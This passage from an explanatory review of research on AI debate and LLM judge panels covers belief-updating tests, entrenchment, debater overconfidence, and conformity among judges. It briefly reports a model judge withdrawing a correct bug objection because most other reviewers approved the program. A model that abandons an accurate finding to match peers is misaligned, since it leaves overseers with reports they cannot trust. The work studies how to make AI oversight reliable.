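1. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)], which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q).
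2. The judge knows p before the round, and its average q equals p, so (2p − 1)(p − q) is zero on average.
3. The same holds in every round, so the totals over all rounds are also equal on average.

If a judge's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.9, the movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. The judge's beliefs moved about three times as much as its gain in certainty would warrant.

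A single path like this doesn't show whether a judge is rational, because even a rational judge's movement rarely equals the fall in uncertainty on any one path. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a reasoner starts at 0.5 and receives two independent signals, each right three times out of four. The signals agree with probability 5/8, taking the reasoner from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9, or from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.1. The movement is then 0.085 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.16. The signals disagree with probability 3/8, and the reasoner ends back at 0.5, with a movement of 0.125 and no fall in uncertainty. The movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average, at 0.10 each.

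The judge who went from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.9 could have met strong evidence in round two and even stronger opposing evidence in round three. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational reasoner who starts at 0.5 will have a total movement above about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The judge's total of 0.50 is well below both. Too little movement in a single path is even weaker evidence of irrationality, since a long series of small, unsurprising signals can lead a rational reasoner to near certainty with hardly any movement.

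### Testing the average

An average excess of movement over many claims shows that something is wrong with how the judge updates its verdict. The judge may be overreacting to each new speech or giving too little weight to its earlier conclusions, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. A judge that sides with whichever debater made the last striking point would show this excess. An average shortfall of movement points to the opposite faults, underreaction to new evidence or confirmation bias.

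To run the test, the experimenter subtracts each claim's fall in uncertainty from its movement to get the excess, then divides the average excess by its standard error. Suppose 100 independent claims have an average excess of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20 / √100 = 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors above zero. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would happen by chance about once in 80 experiments. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the movement in the whole dataset adds up to at least 3. In the example with two witnesses, that would take about 30 claims.

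They also report the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, which should be 1. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the ratio was 1.2, so their beliefs moved 20% too much. For prices in a large sports betting market, it was close to 1 after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

Random variation in a judge's answers also looks like overreaction. If each stated probability has an independent random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² of excess movement per round. An error of about ten percentage points (σ = 0.1) adds 0.02 per round, or 0.06 over three rounds, which is more than the whole excess in the example above. To estimate this amount for each round, the experimenter can have the judge read the transcript from before the round twice, in fresh contexts. The average squared difference between the two probabilities is also 2σ²,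 so it can be subtracted from that round's excess. The correction does not work in a continuing conversation, because the judge can see its previous probability and the errors are no longer independent.

The test cannot detect overconfidence in a judge's first step from p = 0.5. The factor (2p − 1) is zero there, so the movement always equals the fall in uncertainty. This matters for debate because experimenters often choose claims on which the judge starts near 0.5. A judge could jump from 0.5 to 95% confidence in one side after the opening speeches, stay there, and be right only 60% of the time. It would still pass, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty would both be 0.2025.

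This judge fails the test once the ground truth is added as a final step. Its probability moves from 0.95 to 1 when it is right and to 0 when it is wrong, so the average excess becomes 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.60), or 0.315. Even then, a judge that ignored the debate and always answered 0.5 would pass if half of the claims were true. The test can show that a judge handles evidence badly, but accuracy is needed to show that the debate helped.

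### Beliefs that move too little

A related test has found the opposite fault in language models. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change next. The score is the slope of a line fitted to changes in belief against prior beliefs, and a rational reasoner scores zero. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 would on average rise by 0.08 more than a belief of 0.1, so strong opinions would drift further towards the extremes. The researchers call this entrenchment.

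They tested six models, each with three sets of instructions, on questions about future events, contested opinions, and whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. Random errors in the ratings cannot explain this result, because they would lower the score, for the same reason that they add movement in the other test.

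When a model debated a copy of itself on questions about future events, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In debates about scientific papers, all 18 were positive and 11 were significant. Debate may therefore protect against entrenchment on some kinds of question but not others. These scores describe the beliefs that the debating models expressed, and a separate judge might respond differently.

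Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. Among models reasoning alone about future events, an entrenchment score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would give. At an entrenchment score of about 0.04, the Brier score was worse than 0.25.

### What later rounds add

If later rounds bring information, the judge's probability for the correct answer should rise on average. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that it does not rise on average under a simple model of debate towards agreement, in which each agent treats its neighbours' answers as new observations. Suppose an agent has five observations, three of them for the correct answer, so its probability for that answer is 0.6. It then reads five other answers, each of which is correct with probability 0.6. On average, this adds three observations for the correct answer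 and two against, which leaves its probability at 0.6. An individual agent's probability may rise or fall, but the group's average does not tend to rise.

The theorem assumes that the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own and that agents exchange only answers. It therefore doesn't cover a debater who points out a passage that the judge has overlooked. Experiments are needed to determine whether later rounds contain such points.

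In early experiments reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates up to six rounds. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second. In consultancies, however, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The researchers suggest that as the judge asked more questions, it deferred less to the consultant.

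They thought that debaters on the true side might avoid the decline by finding better quotations. Their review of human judges' mistakes supports this. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater on the true side had chosen its quotations poorly. Debaters also often repeated old quotations instead of presenting new ones, so a third or fourth round could give the judge more to read without any new evidence.

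In one contrary measurement, GPT-4-Turbo rated possible speeches for persuasiveness, and those for the false side became less convincing from round to round. But the rating paired each speech with a stock reply from the opponent, so it does not show how the judge would have responded to the real exchange. The human judges also seemed to value the later rounds. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, none said they usually decided after round one, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

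In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges decided when to stop. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies lasted four. In 33% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to correct the judge's latest reasoning. Judges may also have stopped early on many claims they got right, so the figure does not prove that stopping early caused the errors. It does suggest requiring one more round whenever the verdict has just flipped.

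Comparing accuracy across debates of different lengths is misleading when judges can stop at will. Judges tend to stop early on easy claims, so longer debates are more often about hard ones. Accuracy could be lower in four-round debates than in shorter ones even if every extra round helped. For a fair comparison, researchers need to fix the number of rounds in advance or track the same claims through every round.

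The clearest recent evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate on programming and logic tasks. Their full debates had two rounds of speeches, and a shorter version left out the rebuttals and ended after the critic's opening speech. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of the tasks.

Between 1% and 6% of verdicts therefore flipped after the rebuttals. Some judges change that share of their verdicts when they just reread the same material, as in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, so the rebuttals may have had no effect. On the 120 logic puzzles, even 6% would be about seven verdicts.

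In the two pairs where debate did not help, the rebuttals may have led the judge to do more of its own checking. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checks in 31% of cases after a full debate, compared with 16% after the opening alone. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 53% and 25%. The extra checking did not make either judge measurably more accurate.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent critique can replace a full debate for labelling a finished answer, and that it uses fewer resources. They do not extend this conclusion to training, where rebuttals might still teach the debaters something. A single critique may also fail for claims like the one about sharks, where the judge cannot itself test an objection.

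### The debaters' own confidence

Debaters can also report how well they think they are doing. If the debater on the false side became less sure of winning as its arguments failed, its confidence could help identify weak cases. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this in 60 three-round debates between ten models on six policy questions. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. By then it had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not the current one.

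| Type of debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. In debates between different models, the estimates added up to about 167% on average by the end, and in 61.7% of those debates both sides put their chance above 75%. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters were also overconfident, giving themselves an average chance of 65%, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

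The steady rise is a separate fault from the high starting point. A rational debater whose confidence was going to grow by ten points, whatever its opponent argued, would have started ten points higher. A debater who followed the averages, from 0.73 to 0.78 to 0.83, would have a movement of 0.005 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.056, gaining about eleven times as much certainty as its movement could justify. The real bets varied around these averages, so their movement was larger, but the upward drift is the same kind of entrenchment that He, Shirado and colleagues measured.

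The timing of the bets may account for part of the rise, since each model had just made its case and had not yet read the reply. But when a reply is expected, the bet should account for it. The debates were also about policy, and a model can rate its chance of winning as high without rating its side as likely to be true. A judge should still give no weight to a debater's rising confidence, because both sides became more confident at once in these debates.

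Log-probabilities offer a less direct measure of confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Low or erratic values may indicate that the model was unsure how to continue. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) examined whether such values also indicate bad reasoning. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, the Constructor, argued for a range of marks for a school essay, and another, the Auditor, criticised the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

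The log-probabilities separated flagged speeches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor, which built a case, and 0.634 for the Auditor, which attacked it. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged speech looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The log-probabilities were therefore a fairly good warning sign for the Constructor but a weak one for the Auditor. A critic can choose among many objections, so its next word may be hard to predict even when its reasoning is sound.

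Both figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the log-probabilities and reported the best. A single model also decided which speeches were faulty, and nobody compared the warnings with correct answers. The researchers plan to extend the work to mathematics and factual questions. For debates about factual claims, it would be useful to compare the log-probabilities in each round with the corrupting flips that follow it.

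## Panels of judges: agreement and independence

Any single judge can misread a debate, so one safeguard is to give the transcript to several judges and let them vote. If seven judges are each right on 70% of claims and err independently, the majority is right on 87.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, as long as each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent.

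Repeated votes by one judge are not independent, because a claim that misleads the judge once tends to mislead it again. Votes from different models may be more independent, but the models were trained on similar text, and in a debate they all read the same speeches. If the side arguing for the true answer in the shark debate omits the confirmed tumours, all seven judges miss them.

### How many judges a panel is worth

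The correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make errors on the same claims. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of claims (0.3 × 0.3). If ρ = 0.5, both are wrong on 19.5%, because the correlation adds 10.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7).

If K judges have the same error rate ε and an average correlation of ρ, the share of judges who are wrong has a variance of ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K. For n independent judges, the variance is ε(1 − ε) / n. The two are equal when

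n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

so this is the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. Seven judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5), or 1.75. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The formula describes how much a panel reduces chance variation, not how accurate its majority is. Two panels with the same ρ can differ in accuracy because ρ describes only pairs of judges, while the majority's accuracy depends on how errors coincide across the whole panel.

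Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The ground truth was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96.

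All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about once in 10,000 unanimous answers. However, a third of the pairs were those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only from its results on the same items. The average judge in the main test was right on about 67.5%, so the vote was about 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. A panel therefore offers some protection to an experimenter who does not know which judge to trust, although testing judges on claims with known answers might find a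 good one with fewer resources.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, judged whether answers to test questions were correct. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers also tested all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The panels' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, so the best panel beat Phi-4 by 0.06 points but used three times the computation. With 64,824 verdicts per judge, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.12 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

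Unlike debate judges, these judges had a reference answer to compare with. Their accuracy may also be close to the highest the test allows, because an error in the automatic scoring counts against every judge.

### Seven judges read one another's verdicts

Instead of voting separately, judges can first discuss a claim with one another, as the models do in a debate towards agreement.

Shu tested how this affects a panel of seven models from seven providers. The judges decided whether each of 600 programs solved the problem it was written for. The ground truth came from running the programs on a full set of tests. The judges first gave blind verdicts. In each of three later rounds, they saw the other six verdicts, without names, and up to 400 characters of each judge's reasoning. The table covers the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round.

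| | Blind | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Panels split 4–3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual verdicts that flipped | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Unanimity rose by 56 points in a single round, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Of the 270 flips that judges made in round one after seeing a clear majority among the others, 260 (96.3%) were towards that majority. The majority was right on more than nine programs in ten, so most of the flips towards it were probably corrections. The panel's accuracy hardly changed because the majority already had the verdict that the dissenters adopted.

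Discussion made the remaining errors harder to notice. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and the judges were unanimous on only 8 of those. After round three, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them.

Shu emphasises that judges had disagreed on two-thirds of the original errors. But about 60% of the blind votes in this sample were split, so a split vote was a weak warning of error. By my count from the published totals, the majority was wrong on about 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. A 4–3 split was a stronger warning. Among all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the other votes.

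A single better-informed judge could overturn only those close votes. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This corrected the verdict on two programs before the discussion and changed no verdicts after it.

#### What made the judges agree

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated round one with different information. The table compares the results for 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

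| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind verdicts) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity came from judges looking again without any information about the other judges. This may be because a careful second reading corrects isolated slips, which leaves more judges with the same verdict. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in each of the four conditions, so the other judges' verdicts affected the direction of the changes more than their number.

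This influence is clearest with the random verdicts, which were unrelated to the program but set to "correct" 82% of the time to match the judges' usual rate. In a slightly larger sample, 89.5% of flips were towards the random majority. That figure may overstate the influence, since a judge taking a second look at a working program would often switch to "correct" anyway. But the panel was also less unanimous with random verdicts than with none, so they must have drawn some judges away from the verdicts they would have reached on a second look alone.

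Adding the real reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). In one case, a judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection, pointing out that "the majority of reviewers" had approved the program. The excerpts were short, so longer arguments might have had more effect.

#### The cases that went missing

Shu's sample shrank because a program was dropped as soon as one judge gave an unreadable verdict. Only 323 of the 600 programs remained after round one. The blind panel had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the 277 lost programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority had also been right less often on the lost programs (70.8% against 92.0%).

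Comparing all 600 blind votes with the 323 later ones would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, which exaggerates the effect by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by following the same programs through every round, so the results apply mainly to easier cases.

One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But that analysis covered only 298 programs, so it recovered few of the contested cases. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

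An experimenter who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore save the blind verdicts before any discussion.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Besides testing single judges, Carro and colleagues tested panels by combining individual people's verdicts on actual debates into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (p = 0.028), which is consistent with 31 and 45 correct votes out of 72.

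Most of this rise seems to come from the debate rather than the voting. In the pooled data from people who judged alone or before a discussion, individual verdicts were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so the vote added only about one percentage point. The groups also had more room to improve because they started unusually low, as a majority vote tends to make the result worse when fewer than half of the people are right. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised final accuracy to 65.3%, but this means only two more groups were right than with an ordinary vote.

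Discussion among people did not measurably improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When one person instead discussed the claim with two models, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

The judges in the model panels again had assigned beliefs. The majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half, so panels that always followed their majority would be right 50% of the time.

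| Panel and procedure | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, no consensus required | 51.1%* | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, no consensus required | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges with varied models and personas | 58.3% | 64.3% |

*This figure is from before the debate, and the others are from after the debate but before the discussion.

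Requiring consensus significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.022). Most of the drop occurred in panels whose majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Outnumbered judges changed their verdict in 53.8% of cases when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it did not.

Only the varied seven-judge panels improved significantly (p = 0.006). When outnumbered, judges on these panels gave up wrong verdicts more often (27.8%) than right ones (11.1%). On panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right verdicts more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%).

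The judges in these panels differed in both model and persona, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. These panels were also more accurate before the debate, so some judges may have known the answer despite their assigned belief and explained it to the rest. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in varied panels, so the improvement does not show that discussion is better than a vote. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any procedure.

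### When a panel has settled

If most of the change happens early, further rounds waste computation. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proposed a rule for stopping. Their panels had seven copies of one model, which discussed each item until they agreed or reached a limit of ten rounds. The stopping rule examines the results for a whole dataset after each round:

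1. For every item, count how many of the seven judges are right.
2. Fit a curve that describes how the judges' success rate varies from item to item.
3. Measure the largest gap between this curve and the one from the previous round.
4. Stop when the gap has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The curve in step 2 allows for differences in difficulty between items. The probability ψ that a judge is right is the same for all seven judges on a given item, but it is higher for easy items than for hard ones. A Beta distribution describes this variation with two parameters, α and β, and has an average of α / (α + β). For a given ψ, the number of correct judges follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in seven tosses of a biased coin. When ψ is drawn from a Beta distribution for each item, the number of correct judges follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With α = β = 1, for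 example, every value of ψ is equally likely, and so is every count from 0 to 7.

Hu and colleagues combine two such distributions, so that one can describe items the panel mostly gets right and the other items it mostly gets wrong. If S is the number of correct judges and BB stands for Beta-Binomial, then

S ~ w × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(7, α₂, β₂),

where w is the share of items in one of the groups. A program estimates the five parameters by expectation-maximisation. It starts with rough values and works out how likely each item is to belong to each group. It then refits both distributions using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

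The gap in step 3 is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the curves from consecutive rounds at any success rate. Suppose 30% of items fall below a success rate of 0.4 on the first curve and 33% on the second. The gap at 0.4 is then 0.03. If no other gap is larger, the statistic is 0.03 and the round counts towards stopping.

The rule stopped the discussions after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never more than about one point below that of the full ten rounds.

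Step 1 requires the correct answers, so researchers can't use the rule to decide when to stop judging new claims. They can use it to choose a number of rounds on claims with known answers, then apply that number elsewhere. Counting the judges who call a claim true, instead of those who are right, would remove the need for correct answers, but it would be a different test.

Individual verdicts can also keep changing after the distribution has settled. If ten items go from seven correct judges to none, while ten others go from none to seven, the distribution stays the same and the statistic is zero, even though the panel has reversed its verdict on all 20 items. The flip measures for single claims would detect this.

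A stable panel can be wrong. On one dataset, most panels had either seven correct judges or none by round two. Both outcomes are stable, and they look the same without ground truth.

### Does discussion beat a vote?

Hu and colleagues argue that discussion should be more accurate than a vote on the judges' first answers. They assume that each task has a "true concept", the right way to understand it, which makes correct answers more likely. Judges can only infer this concept from the task and from one another's answers. If at least one first answer reflects the true concept, the other judges can learn from it. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that the answer after discussion is more likely to be right than the initial majority.

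One assumption is that judges' answers are independent once the concept is fixed. Kohli's results make this doubtful for real models, which share mistakes that item difficulty does not explain. One good answer may also be too little to outweigh several bad ones. Suppose the good answer is twice as likely under the true concept as under a false one, while six bad answers are each twice as likely under the false concept. An undecided judge who combined all seven using Bayes' rule would favour the false concept by 32 to 1.

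The paper's experiments give the theorem only partial support. Discussion beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was about 0.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets, by an average of 2.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

*Debate or Vote* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its theoretical model, agents count one another's answers as votes, and an agent's belief in the correct answer does not rise on average. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents use those answers as clues to the right way of understanding the task. The theorems do not contradict each other, because their models differ on whether a correct answer has more influence than an equally common wrong one.

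*Debate or Vote* also tests the two methods by having five copies of a model answer questions from seven test sets. The table shows average accuracy, using the best of nine discussion procedures for each model.

| Model | One copy | Vote among five | Best discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting was more accurate than discussion for both Qwen and Llama, and five rounds of discussion were usually less accurate than two. However, Qwen's result depends on arithmetic, where voting reached 99.0% and the discussion procedure with the best average reached only 76.0%. Without the two mathematics tests, that procedure leads voting by about 1.3 points with Qwen, while voting stays ahead with Llama. On medical questions, the test closest to factual claims, discussion did slightly better with Qwen and voting slightly better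 with Llama.

#### The same evidence, read again

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) examined panels that decided whether a document supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat played a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They read the same evidence, gave their verdicts, read one another's arguments and decided again.

Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. The single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these differences do not measure the effect of discussion. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on the dataset where the panel had led by 8.5 points, the panel scored 1.3 points lower than the single judge.

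The comparisons within the panel are more useful. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything said in the first, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The median was 0.068, so the judges mostly repeated themselves. Their errors were also strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93. By the formula for effective judges, the panel of three is worth between 1.1 and 1.4 independent judges, depending on the dataset.

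Rewriting the prompts did not solve this problem. Ji tried seven sets of rewritten prompts on 120 claims, and the panel got 49 of the claims wrong with the original prompts and with every rewrite. The best rewrite corrected seven verdicts, all on claims the panel had previously declined to decide. Ji suggests using different models or giving the judges different evidence, but did not test either.

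#### What discussion has to recover

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offer a way to reconcile these results. A discussion can gain over a vote by rescuing a correct minority or by producing a correct answer that nobody gave at first. It loses when it overturns a correct majority. Its net gain is therefore

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L.

V is the share of questions on which the vote is right. H, the "recoverable headroom", is the share on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and N is the share on which no agent is right. R is the rate at which discussion corrects the answers in H, I is the same rate for N, and L is the rate at which discussion turns the right answers in V into wrong ones.

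Suppose a panel's majority vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a correct minority is outvoted on 12, and no judge is right on the other 18. If discussion corrects 4 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but makes 3 of the 70 wrong, the panel gets two more questions right overall. When the judges are copies of one model, they often outvote a correct minority on only a few questions, because the copies tend to be wrong on the same ones. In Shu's experiment, a correct minority was outvoted on 16 of 291 programs, and discussion corrected at most two of those 16.

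Zhao and colleagues compared discussion among four agents with a vote on 20 separate answers, which used a similar amount of computation. Discussion raised average accuracy from 71.6% to 74.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 58.2% to 60.1% for OLMo-3-7B. But 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's 3.2-point gain came from one set of 60 questions about morality.

The researchers then built more varied groups by slightly altering a model's weights and choosing versions that answered different questions correctly. The added variety helped slightly. Over five runs, these groups beat ordinary discussion by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average.

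In a further test, Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of discussion by giving the agents' answers to a final judge either before any discussion or after several rounds. Without discussion, the judge raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. After three rounds, accuracy reached 78.5%, so discussion added about two percentage points.

They also checked whether agents respond to good reasoning or only to how many other agents agree. In one experiment, they kept the question and the available answers fixed and changed only the messages from other agents. Three messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The increase could be simple conformity, like that of Shu's judges, because none of the control messages supported a wrong answer.

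Their other experiment is more convincing. They took a correct and an incorrect argument of equal length and removed every mention of the answer. The correct argument made the model favour the right answer more in all four combinations of model and dataset. Models can therefore distinguish better reasoning from worse to some extent, even when the argument does not state which answer it supports.
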